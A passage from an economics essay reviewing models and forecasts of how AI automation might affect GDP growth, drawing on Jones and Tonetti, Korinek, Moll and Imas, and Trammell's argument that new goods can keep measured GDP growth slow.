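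Faster automation therefore raises growth only while it lasts. If AI doubled x to 3.4 percent, growth from this source would double to 4.9 percent a year. If x later fell back to 1.7 percent, growth would fall back too, but GDP would stay higher than it would have been without the speedup.

Growth falls much further if machines can never do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of the tasks in American private business in 2023. At the historical pace, machines would need nearly 80 years to reduce that to 5 percent. If they could go no further, output per person would eventually be about 8.5 times as high by Jones and Tonetti's formula, even if people got no better at their work. After that, output per person could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, a rate they assume to be 0.5 percent a year. Automation would therefore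 bring a one-time gain, though it would look like steady growth for most of a century.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti are unusual in trying to measure this process as well as model it. From ChatGPT's estimates, they put the share of tasks that machines did in private business at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They combined these figures with official data on productivity and incomes, using the equation

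TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere, such as better management of whole companies. For private business, TFP growth comes to −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Nearly all TFP growth since 1950 would then come from machines improving faster than people.

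In this framework, automating a task doesn't raise productivity at first, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine once the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves much more than the worker would have.

Freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87 percent of later TFP growth. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35 percent almost to zero, and further improvements would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy. Capital's share actually rose to 42 percent. Freezing automation as late as 1987 would have eliminated about half of the TFP growth in both retail trade and the software industry over the next 30 years.

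The 87 percent is uncertain because it depends on the assumed elasticity as well as on ChatGPT's estimates. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same calculation gives a loss of 134 percent, meaning that productivity would have fallen without new automation. That elasticity also implies that baseline productivity shrank by at least 0.9 percent a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. Either the elasticity is lower than 0.5, as Jones and Tonetti think, or ChatGPT's estimates of automation are too high.

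The calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines, while walking and handling objects are hard for them. The assumption seems reasonable for computers, but nobody has tested it across the whole economy.

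### When machines do everything

If machines could do every task, including building more machines, output would be proportional to the number of machines, and the economy would grow at the rate

growth = saving rate × output per machine − depreciation

Suppose 100 machines each produce 0.5 units of output a year, for a total of 50 units. People save 20 percent of it and use those savings to build 10 new machines, while 5 percent of the old machines wear out. The next year there are 105 machines, so the economy has grown 5 percent. If each machine produced 1 unit, people could build 20 new machines that year, and growth would be 15 percent.

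The same formula describes the growth of capital today. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people invest 20 percent of output, each dollar of capital initially produces about $0.40 of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, so capital grows 3 percent a year. But the effect of saving more is different.

If saving rose to 30 percent today, capital would grow 7 percent a year at first. But there would be no extra workers to use the new machines, so each one would add less than the last. Growth would return to its old rate, leaving the economy about 22 percent larger than it would otherwise have been if capital earns a third of income. In a fully automated economy, extra machines need no extra workers, so output per machine does not fall and the higher saving rate raises growth permanently. For the same reason, a one-time improvement in machines would also raise growth permanently.

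If machines keep improving, growth keeps accelerating. Suppose output per machine starts at 0.5 and rises 3 percent a year. Growth starts at 5 percent and reaches 15 percent after about 23 years and 35 percent after about 47.

Land and natural resources can stop this acceleration. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which resources always receive 5 percent of income and machines receive nearly all the rest. More machines then have to share the same resources, so output per machine falls as they multiply, unless technology improves. Long-run growth is

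growth of output = growth of technology / resources' share of income

and with technology improving 1 percent a year, output grows 20 percent a year. With today's economy in place of the automated one, the same improvement in technology would give about 1.5 percent per person. But if technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop as well. Fixed resources therefore turn a one-time improvement in machines back into a level effect, though a very large one.

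Growth also depends on saving. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde has a model of automation that gives growth of either 11.7 or 2.2 percent a year, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). The simple formula is just as sensitive to saving. If each machine produced 1 unit a year, growth would be 11.7 percent with a saving rate of 16.7 percent, and 2.2 percent with a rate of 7.2 percent.

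Automation could raise or lower saving. It moves income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more of it, but many owners are retired people who are spending their savings. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth if machines keep improving, because the return becomes high enough to keep people saving.

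Machines might also become able to build other machines without being able to make everything people consume. Suppose the number of machines grows 15 percent a year, while restaurants, hospitals and other consumer businesses still need workers and pay a third of their income to capital. Consumption then grows only 5 percent a year. (Even with full automation, measured growth could be slow if people kept moving their spending to new kinds of goods.)

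### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti's simulations combine research, automation and investment. In them, people spend a fixed share of output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines more than they improve people, so firms give machines more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research.

In the slow simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without any acceleration. In the fast simulation, the gap is 9.5 points, as in the computer industry since 1987. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

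Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy, since land, energy or something else would become scarce first. The dates in the fast simulation also need some care, because it begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the American trend. If growth rose above the trend in 2026 instead, the same 40-year process would end in the mid-2060s.

The numbers have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 simulation had income 19 percent above trend in 2060, compared with 13 percent in the March version. In the slides for Jones's May talk, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. Growth still accelerates in every version, but slowly if machines take over tasks only as fast as they have in the past.

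Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation twice, once with people always keeping 3 percent of tasks and once with machines eventually doing everything. In the slow simulation, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. Growth then becomes explosive if machines eventually do everything, but falls to about 0.5 percent a year if people keep their 3 percent. If the world resembles this simulation, no one will be able to tell from GDP figures for decades whether AI has a level effect or a growth effect.

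What happens in the very long run, if the share of human tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, depends on a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ. When total output rises 1 percent, research spending does too, and the new ideas and automation that follow eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below one, each round of this feedback is smaller than the last, and long-run growth per person settles at

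Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above one, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. In the slow simulation, with population growing 1 percent a year, growth per person would reach 19 percent, but only after a very long time.

No one can measure Φ precisely enough to predict long-run growth. The formula gives 9 percent a year if Φ is 0.90 and 49 percent if it is 0.98. The model is therefore much more informative about growth over the next few decades than about the long-run rate.

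### Why research adds little by 2030

The Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, has published scenarios for a much shorter period, 2026 to 2030. In them, Korinek and colleagues model three speeds of AI progress. They give no probabilities and don't present any scenario as a forecast.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI (percent) |
|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6 |
| Substantial | +8.3 |
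| Extreme | +32 |

Almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario.

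Faster research from AI adds surprisingly little to output per worker in any of the scenarios. Even in the extreme one, it adds well under 1 percent by 2030. This is partly because a one-time increase in research takes a long time to have much effect. With the values in the example above, a 20 percent increase in research effort would raise the stock of ideas by only about 0.7 percent after four years. In the model, physical tasks also limit research, because AI can do only the cognitive tasks.

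The model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. It therefore can't produce explosive growth, and Korinek and colleagues say their figures for research are probably a lower bound. The omission matters less over four years than over twenty, but if AI were doing most research by 2028, even the figures for 2030 could be much too low.

The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario comes mainly from AI taking over existing work very quickly. If AI did almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and then went no further, growth would drop back once firms had finished adjusting, but GDP would remain much higher than it would have been without AI.

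### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that such growth is possible in theory. A slightly extended textbook model produces it with seemingly innocuous numbers, because machines that replace workers remove labor as the limit on growth. But they think that five assumptions would all have to hold in practice:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, and relatively little on things that machines can't fully produce.
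3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The assumption about spending covers more than consumer tastes. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs that are hard to automate, services people want from another person, and physical inputs that stay scarce, any of which can limit growth. If machines made half of everything and their output doubled every year, GDP would grow quickly at first, but growth would fade if people then spent most of their money on the other half.

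Moll and Imas's condition about buyers and investment is different because it can fail even if machines are technically able to do everything. The island where machines stand idle because their owners want only a few fish is an extreme example. In a milder failure, firms would decide not to build factories because they doubted enough people could afford the products.

Jones makes a related point about cyberattacks. If every part of the economy depends on every other, damage to one part can be very costly, and someone could use a powerful AI to hack the financial system. AI would then do harm while weak links were still delaying its benefits.

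Of the five, explosive progress in research is the least convincing requirement. A fully automated economy with a saving rate of 20 percent and one unit of output per machine would grow 15 percent a year with no new ideas. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario also reaches 15 percent, with almost no contribution from research. Faster research would make double-digit growth more likely and could make it last longer, but it isn't necessary for a few years of such growth.

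The five conditions are also connected. AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research too, and firms would have more reason to invest if machines were improving rapidly. Treating the conditions as independent would therefore understate the chance of double-digit growth.

Still, Moll and Imas have good reasons to doubt that everything will happen within their horizon of 10 to 15 years. They have bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. This is a safer prediction than the one in their article, because they would win even if growth reached 12 percent.

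### Objections to the weak-links view

Jones thinks large gains will take decades because growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of the economy's weak links are gone. His example is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defense research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. In the journal version of his essay, he expects that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if nearly all the weak links eventually disappear.

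Coey objects that this relies on a model that includes little specific to AI. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, all ideas go into one pool, which improves machines at every task. But companies have the strongest incentive to work on whatever is holding production back. If AI made software free and electricians expensive, for example, investors would put more money into robots that could do electrical work.

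This is a good objection, but Jones and Tonetti's automation rates already reflect some of the same incentive, because they come from a history in which rising wages encouraged inventors to replace expensive workers. Directed research would make growth faster than in their slow simulation only if AI made that research more effective than it was in the past.

Coey also points out that AI could change the research process itself, perhaps by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier work or to choose which experiments to run. The slow simulation is very sensitive to this. If β fell from 3 to 2 with everything else unchanged, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Even a fall to 2.8 would be enough. The explosion could still be a long way off, because Φ determines where growth is heading more than how soon it gets there.

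The model also doesn't distinguish ideas for better AI from other ideas. If AI researchers improved AI, which then did more AI research, AI could progress much faster than it would through the slow loop in which the whole economy has to grow before people spend more on research. Coey doesn't model this, and the effect on GDP would still depend on how quickly better AI could relieve the remaining bottlenecks.

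Another suggestion is to treat AI as a population of digital workers, which companies can expand by buying more computing power. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already fully replace people at any task they can do, so adding digital workers would not by itself remove the weak links. Digital workers would make a big difference if they were general enough to learn new tasks without a separate invention for each one.

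Lastly, people and AI may do the hardest tasks together. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so progress on the tasks left to people depends on people getting better at them without help from machines. If AI helped nurses and electricians work faster, growth could stay well above 0.5 percent a year even if machines never replaced them. Coey acknowledges that proposing such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

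A blogger who heard Jones speak expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because of general-purpose AI. The blogger thinks robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. On this view, Jones and Tonetti's long history of automation is a poor guide, because each earlier machine could do only a few tasks. Their data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different tasks.

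If the prediction about robots is right, growth could be much faster than in either simulation. But the evidence for it comes largely from AI's rapid progress at computer tasks and from early demonstrations of robot dexterity, which don't show that robots will soon be cheap and reliable enough to rewire an old building. Firms would also have to make very many robots. If factories built 5 million a year and each replaced one worker, replacing 100 million workers would take 20 years. It would take much less time if the robots could build more robots, which is the case where growth depends on saving and output per machine.

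### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters expect an outcome much closer to the slow simulation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

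Half a percentage point is a modest effect, but it compounds. After 25 years, an economy growing 2.5 percent a year would be 13 percent larger than one growing 2 percent.

Karger and colleagues also asked the experts about a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which systems outperform people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that scenario, the experts expected the economy to grow by around 4 percent a year. They expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline. After 25 years, 4 percent growth would make the economy 62 percent larger than 2 percent growth would, but 4 percent is far below the rates that some AI industry leaders predict.

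The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a similar stalemate, in which economists and AI insiders remained far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. Further progress in AI may therefore do little to settle the argument. Someone who already expects AI to surpass people at most tasks, and still forecasts 4 percent growth, has no reason to change that forecast when it happens. Faster productivity growth in construction or nursing would be a better reason to change it, because those are the kinds of work that would hold the economy back, according to the weak-links view.

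## How new kinds of goods can slow measured growth

The economist Philip Trammell argues that machines could take over all production and make people far better off while real GDP grew no faster than it does today. Once machines made today's goods abundant, people might spend most of their money on new goods whose quantity grows slowly. Real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending, so it would mostly reflect these slow-growing goods. This could happen even if the data were accurate and machines could do every job.

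### When real GDP tracks welfare

Real GDP tracks welfare exactly if everyone has the same homothetic preferences and statisticians measure everything continuously. Economists can describe such preferences with a utility function that doubles whenever people have twice as much of every good:

U(kx) = k × U(x)

where x is the list of quantities and k is any positive number. Trammell shows that the growth of real consumption then equals the growth of U. Since U depends only on what people have now, the order in which they got it makes no difference. If one good adds 1 percent to real consumption this year and another adds 2 percent next year, the total is about 3 percent, and it would be the same if the second good had grown first.

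Real preferences don't meet this condition. Most importantly for Trammell's argument, there seems to be a limit to how much good any one kind of product can do someone. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today, according to a passage that Pethokoukis quotes in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. More of the goods he could already buy, such as carriages, would not have made up for the lack of antibiotics.

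In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy that produces only horses. Real consumption doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so it can rise without limit. But no number of horses would give someone the life of a middle-class American today.

### Food and string quartets

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) models an economy that at first produces only food, with productivity growing 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and productivity in performing quartets grows 1 percent a year. People can get only a limited amount of utility from each good, and they already have plenty of food, so they shift more and more of their work and spending to quartets. As they do, GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent.

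Suppose, for example, that c units of either good give a person c/(1 + c) units of utility, which is always less than 1. When quartets appear, each person has 10 units of food, and quartets are just too expensive for anyone to buy. The table compares this economy with one where nobody ever invents them.

| Years after invention | Quartets' share (percent) | GDP growth (percent) | Real GDP | Real GDP, no quartets | Utility | Utility, no quartets |
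|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 48 | 3.1 | 263 | 339 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 73 | 2.1 | 489 | 1,147 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 93 | 1.3 | 1,072 | 13,150 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

After a century, the economy without quartets has 12 times the GDP of the economy with them, but its people are worse off. The gap in GDP keeps widening because the economy without quartets grows 5 percent a year forever, while the other's growth slows toward 1 percent.

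Trammell extends the example to a long list of possible goods, in which the second grows half as fast as the first, the third a third as fast, and so on. Each invention makes people better off but slows GDP growth, which eventually settles at 5/n percent a year if people invent n goods, or 0.5 percent with ten goods.

Even in that economy, GDP would look like a good measure of prosperity. Countries with higher GDP would have more of every available good. GDP and living standards would both fall in recessions and rise over the centuries. Economists have found the same correlations in real data, but these don't show that, of two possible futures, the one with higher GDP is better.

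### Inventing a good and then losing it

In the quartet example, suppose that after 100 years people gradually forget how to play, until nobody buys quartets. Food productivity doesn't change, and all the musicians go back to producing food. People now have exactly what they would have had if nobody had ever invented quartets.

Measured GDP, though, falls from 1,072 to about 24, compared with 13,150 in the economy that never had quartets. The final figure is less than a quarter of the level when quartets first appeared, even though people now have more than 130 times as much food. The growth in food added little to measured GDP because it happened while people were spending mostly on quartets, but the loss of quartets reduced measured GDP a lot.

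In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell describes two versions of American history that are identical in 1950 and in 2025, but in one the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Even with perfect data, chained GDP could grow by different amounts in the two versions, which economists call path dependence. Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". The interviewer, Anson Ho, prefers to compare it to work in physics, which can depend on the route between two points as well as on the points themselves.

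The distortion from changing budgets seems to have been modest in the United States. *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2024) corrects real consumption per household for the way budgets change with income, which lowers annual growth from 1955 to 2019 by 0.18 percentage points. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* (Baqaee and Burstein, 2023) finds that the Baumol effect matters twice as much for welfare if spending shifted because people got richer or their tastes changed, rather than because prices changed. Both results suggest that official figures have overstated welfare growth, whereas in Trammell's examples they understate it.

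But Jaravel and Lashkari work from observed prices and spending, so their correction can't include what a good would have been worth before it existed. Oberfield (2023), in *Inequality and Measured Growth*, identifies another gain that price indexes leave out. For example, if air fares fall for decades before a family can afford to fly, the family eventually benefits from the whole decline, but an index based on its spending includes only the part after it starts flying.

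### A good that doubles every year

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, applies the same reasoning to AI. There are two goods, and each person's utility is

U = log(good 1) + good 2

so every doubling of good 1 adds the same amount of utility, while every unit of good 2 adds 1. At first only good 1 exists, and its quantity grows 2 percent a year. When people have one unit of it each, a technological advance automates all production and also makes good 2 possible.

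For the next 14 years, productivity in both goods grows at a continuously compounded rate of 30 percent a year. People want no more of good 1 at these prices, so they put everything extra into good 2 and end up with 66 units of it. GDP also grows 30 percent a year. After that, productivity in good 1 doubles every year, but productivity in good 2 stops growing.

People now buy twice as much of good 1 every year at half the price, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth is

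100 percent × 1/67 + 0 percent × 66/67 = 1.5 percent

(It would be closer to 1 percent if chained in many small steps.) If nobody had invented good 2, GDP growth would have risen from 2 percent to 30 percent and then to 100 percent. Yet people would need more than 10²⁸ times as much of good 1 to make up for losing good 2.

The usual complaint about new goods is that statisticians miss what the first units were worth to their buyers, a gap GDP-B is meant to fill. Trammell avoids this problem by having good 2 start at the lowest price at which people want none of it. Statisticians can then record every later fall in its price, so they miss no surplus.

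The example is less extreme than the final growth rate suggests, because GDP rises 67-fold before growth slows. Anyone watching GDP would see the boom, and would be wrong only if they assumed it had to continue or took the later 1.5 percent growth as a sign that technology had stopped advancing.

### When each good in turn becomes free

In the essay, Trammell describes an economy with an endless sequence of goods. Each one improves faster and faster until it becomes free and people can have as much of it as they want. By then, they spend money only on goods that are still scarce. The fastest-improving goods are always the ones about to become free, but their share of spending shrinks as their growth accelerates. In the model, these two effects cancel exactly, so GDP growth never changes.

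Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books. In an economy where people read only old stories, the growth of every good would already have exploded.

He tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since new kinds of goods, rather than more people, became its main source. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, reaches a similar result by a different route. In Horii's model, a constant number of new goods appears each year, and neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any one of them grows exponentially. Measured GDP can still grow at a steady percentage rate if new goods keep arriving, each becomes cheaper relative to newer ones, and people spend little on very old goods. Light and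 cloth, for example, have become cheaper relative to newer goods, and people now spend little on them.

Horii finds that measured GDP tends to understate how much better off people become, because it includes only part of the benefit of new goods. He asks whether a person today would agree to live 200 years ago with an arbitrarily large budget. If someone would refuse, no sum of money could measure how much better off they are living today.

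AI could still raise GDP growth in these models. Growth is constant in Trammell's model because the goods become free at a constant pace. If AI doubled the speed of the whole sequence, GDP growth would double too. For prosperity to take off while GDP did not, AI would have to change which goods people invent, as well as how quickly they invent them.

### Whether this is just the Baumol effect

Trammell considers his argument closely related to the Baumol effect but distinct from it. People who apply the Baumol effect to AI usually assume that machines can't do some existing work, and that this work holds back growth as everything else gets cheap. In Trammell's version, machines can do everything, and goods that didn't exist before hold back growth.

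Jess Riedel, commenting on the 2025 post, thought this was still basically the Baumol effect. Suppose people could always have made good 2, but it was too expensive for anyone to want. Productivity grows at a constant rate in making each good, quickly for good 1 and slowly for good 2. People buy only good 1 until they have enough, then start buying good 2, and GDP growth falls toward the slower rate. The slowdown happens without any automation or invention, so the cause must be what people want.

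Riedel also thought the past was a reasonable guide to the effects of AI. If AI raised productivity growth from 5 to 15 percent in food and from 1 to 3 percent in quartets, GDP growth would still slow as people shifted to quartets. But it would settle at 3 percent, compared with 1 percent without AI.

Trammell accepted the name "Baumol effect" but wanted to correct people who think the effect stops mattering once machines can do every job. He also disagreed that the past was a good guide. If AI only moved the economy faster along its existing path, GDP growth would reliably rise. But a technology able to automate everything would probably also let people make products they would otherwise never have made, and these could improve at very different rates.

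Riedel struggled to think of a product that people could not eventually learn to make without full automation. Trammell then added "new goods" to the title of the post and said he was arguing only that slow growth was possible. He said he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the effect of faster production, and that they could just as well increase growth.

Riedel seems right about the mechanism, and Trammell is right that it doesn't require jobs that only people can do. For a forecast, it matters more whether the new goods would improve slowly.

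### How slow the new goods would have to be

The argument holds only if the quantity of new goods grows slowly while people spend a lot on them. If the output of string quartets had grown 5 percent a year, like that of food, GDP growth would have stayed at 5 percent, and if it had grown 10 percent a year, GDP growth would have risen.

Trammell gives two reasons why a burst of new goods might slow growth. First, researchers have to divide their efforts among more products. If the number of researchers is fixed and work on one good doesn't help with others, doubling the number of goods halves the progress on each. Second, firms often get better at making things through practice, and they get less practice with a new good because they make few units at first.

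But many new goods have improved much faster than old ones, as Trammell acknowledges with the example of semiconductors. American productivity also grew fastest while cars, aircraft and plastics were spreading, whereas in Trammell and Jones's model measured growth slows as quartets spread. This history gives little reason to expect new goods to slow measured growth, though the examples show that they could.

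For GDP growth to stay near 2 percent, the quantity of almost everything people bought would have to grow slowly. If the quantity of older goods doubled every year and people still spent 5 percent of their money on them, those goods alone would add about 5 points to annual growth. If their share were 1 percent, they would add 1 point, and everything else could grow only about 1 percent a year.

Full automation would make such slow growth even harder to sustain. In the quartet model, the number of workers is fixed. If robots played the quartets and the number of robots doubled every year, the number of quartets could double too, even if the robots never got better at playing. New goods could therefore hold growth back only if making them took something that more robots couldn't supply, such as land or time. In the interview, Trammell suggests the example of an advanced product like a nanobot,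 which might have to be made in many consecutive steps.

Even then, growth would jump once machines learned to make the product quickly, unless another slow good had already taken its place. Riedel adds that some people might never have enough, such as people who wanted to build planet-sized computers or explore other galaxies. They would keep spending on whatever machines could multiply fastest, and GDP would grow quickly.

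Trammell told Epoch AI it would be "pretty weird" if this effect indefinitely kept growth as low as it is now. He finds it more plausible that measured growth would stay moderate for a while after the world started to look very different.

### Why GDP could still explode

Trammell's main argument for explosive growth, which assumes homothetic preferences, is that robots could build more robots. As a rough guide to how fast they could eventually reproduce, he notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. If robots matched that rate and the saving rate were 20 percent, the economy would grow about 2.5 million times as fast as it does today. Robots would need enough natural resources to keep this up, but Trammell cites work suggesting that they could get near such rates before resources ran short.

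He also argues that machines working 100 times as fast as people could produce the next thousand years' inventions in ten years. This argument could fail if some research takes a fixed amount of time however many machines work on it, or if faster machines led people to different inventions.

Trammell gives about a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. It might be natural resources, beaches, historical artifacts, some aspects of government or the human touch. Banning people from renting beaches and artifacts, or from working, would remove some of these limits and make GDP grow explosively, but leave people worse off.

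If machines do end up making everything that matters, Trammell's middle estimates for peak growth run from ten times today's rate to a trillion times, with a 1 in 4 chance that it is lower still. The chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate is therefore

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

which makes tenfold his median, or roughly 20 percent a year. These odds are personal judgments and don't come from a model. In the Epoch AI interview, he said growth at least ten times as fast as today's was more likely than not within 50 years.

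Trammell expects much faster GDP growth than most economists do, even though he has done a lot to explain how it might stay slow. He also thinks that if new goods did keep measured growth slow, it would be absurd to conclude that AI had changed little.

### What to measure instead

Trammell rejects using fixed prices, as Wentworth preferred, to judge how strange the future might look. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, GDP at this year's prices might grow enormously, but the world would look much the same.

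He doesn't think any one number can replace GDP. He would track energy consumption to find out how quickly people are using up the universe's resources. GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people attend to things roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

Trammell has looked for early signs of automation by updating and expanding Nordhaus's tests for a singularity, which include capital's share of income. He found no more evidence of one than Nordhaus did. He has also calculated what share of spending on a good goes to owners of capital, after tracing payments back through all the suppliers. If this share approached 100 percent for semiconductors, it would suggest that machines could make chips with almost no human help. The share for semiconductors has stayed at about half, though the data come out only every five years and are always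 well out of date.

To measure how well off people are, Trammell and Jones propose using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which researchers infer from how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If workers want $1,000 a year more to take a job with one extra death per 10,000 workers, the VSL is $10 million. In theory, it equals the utility a person expects from the rest of life, divided by the utility of one more dollar. The second part falls as people get richer, and its rate of change depends on the interest rate and on how impatient people are. This gives

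growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + rate of impatience − interest rate

The formula doesn't need a price index or a list of new goods. In the baseline calculation for the United States from 1940 to 2024, the VSL grew 6.0 percent a year, the rate of impatience was 1.0 percent and the interest rate was 4.7 percent. Lifetime utility therefore grew 2.3 percent a year and rose nearly sevenfold, while conventional calculations based on consumption show it roughly doubling.

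The result is very sensitive to the choice of interest rate. If the correct rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the baseline, it falls 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, although the internet, smartphones and chatbots arrived in that period. The VSL can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality of life. Trammell and Jones note that people may have become more afraid of death because fewer believe in heaven.

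They suggest that benefits of AI missing from GDP may show up as a rising value of a statistical life. For now, only a very large benefit could be detected this way, because an error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes estimated welfare growth by one percentage point a year.
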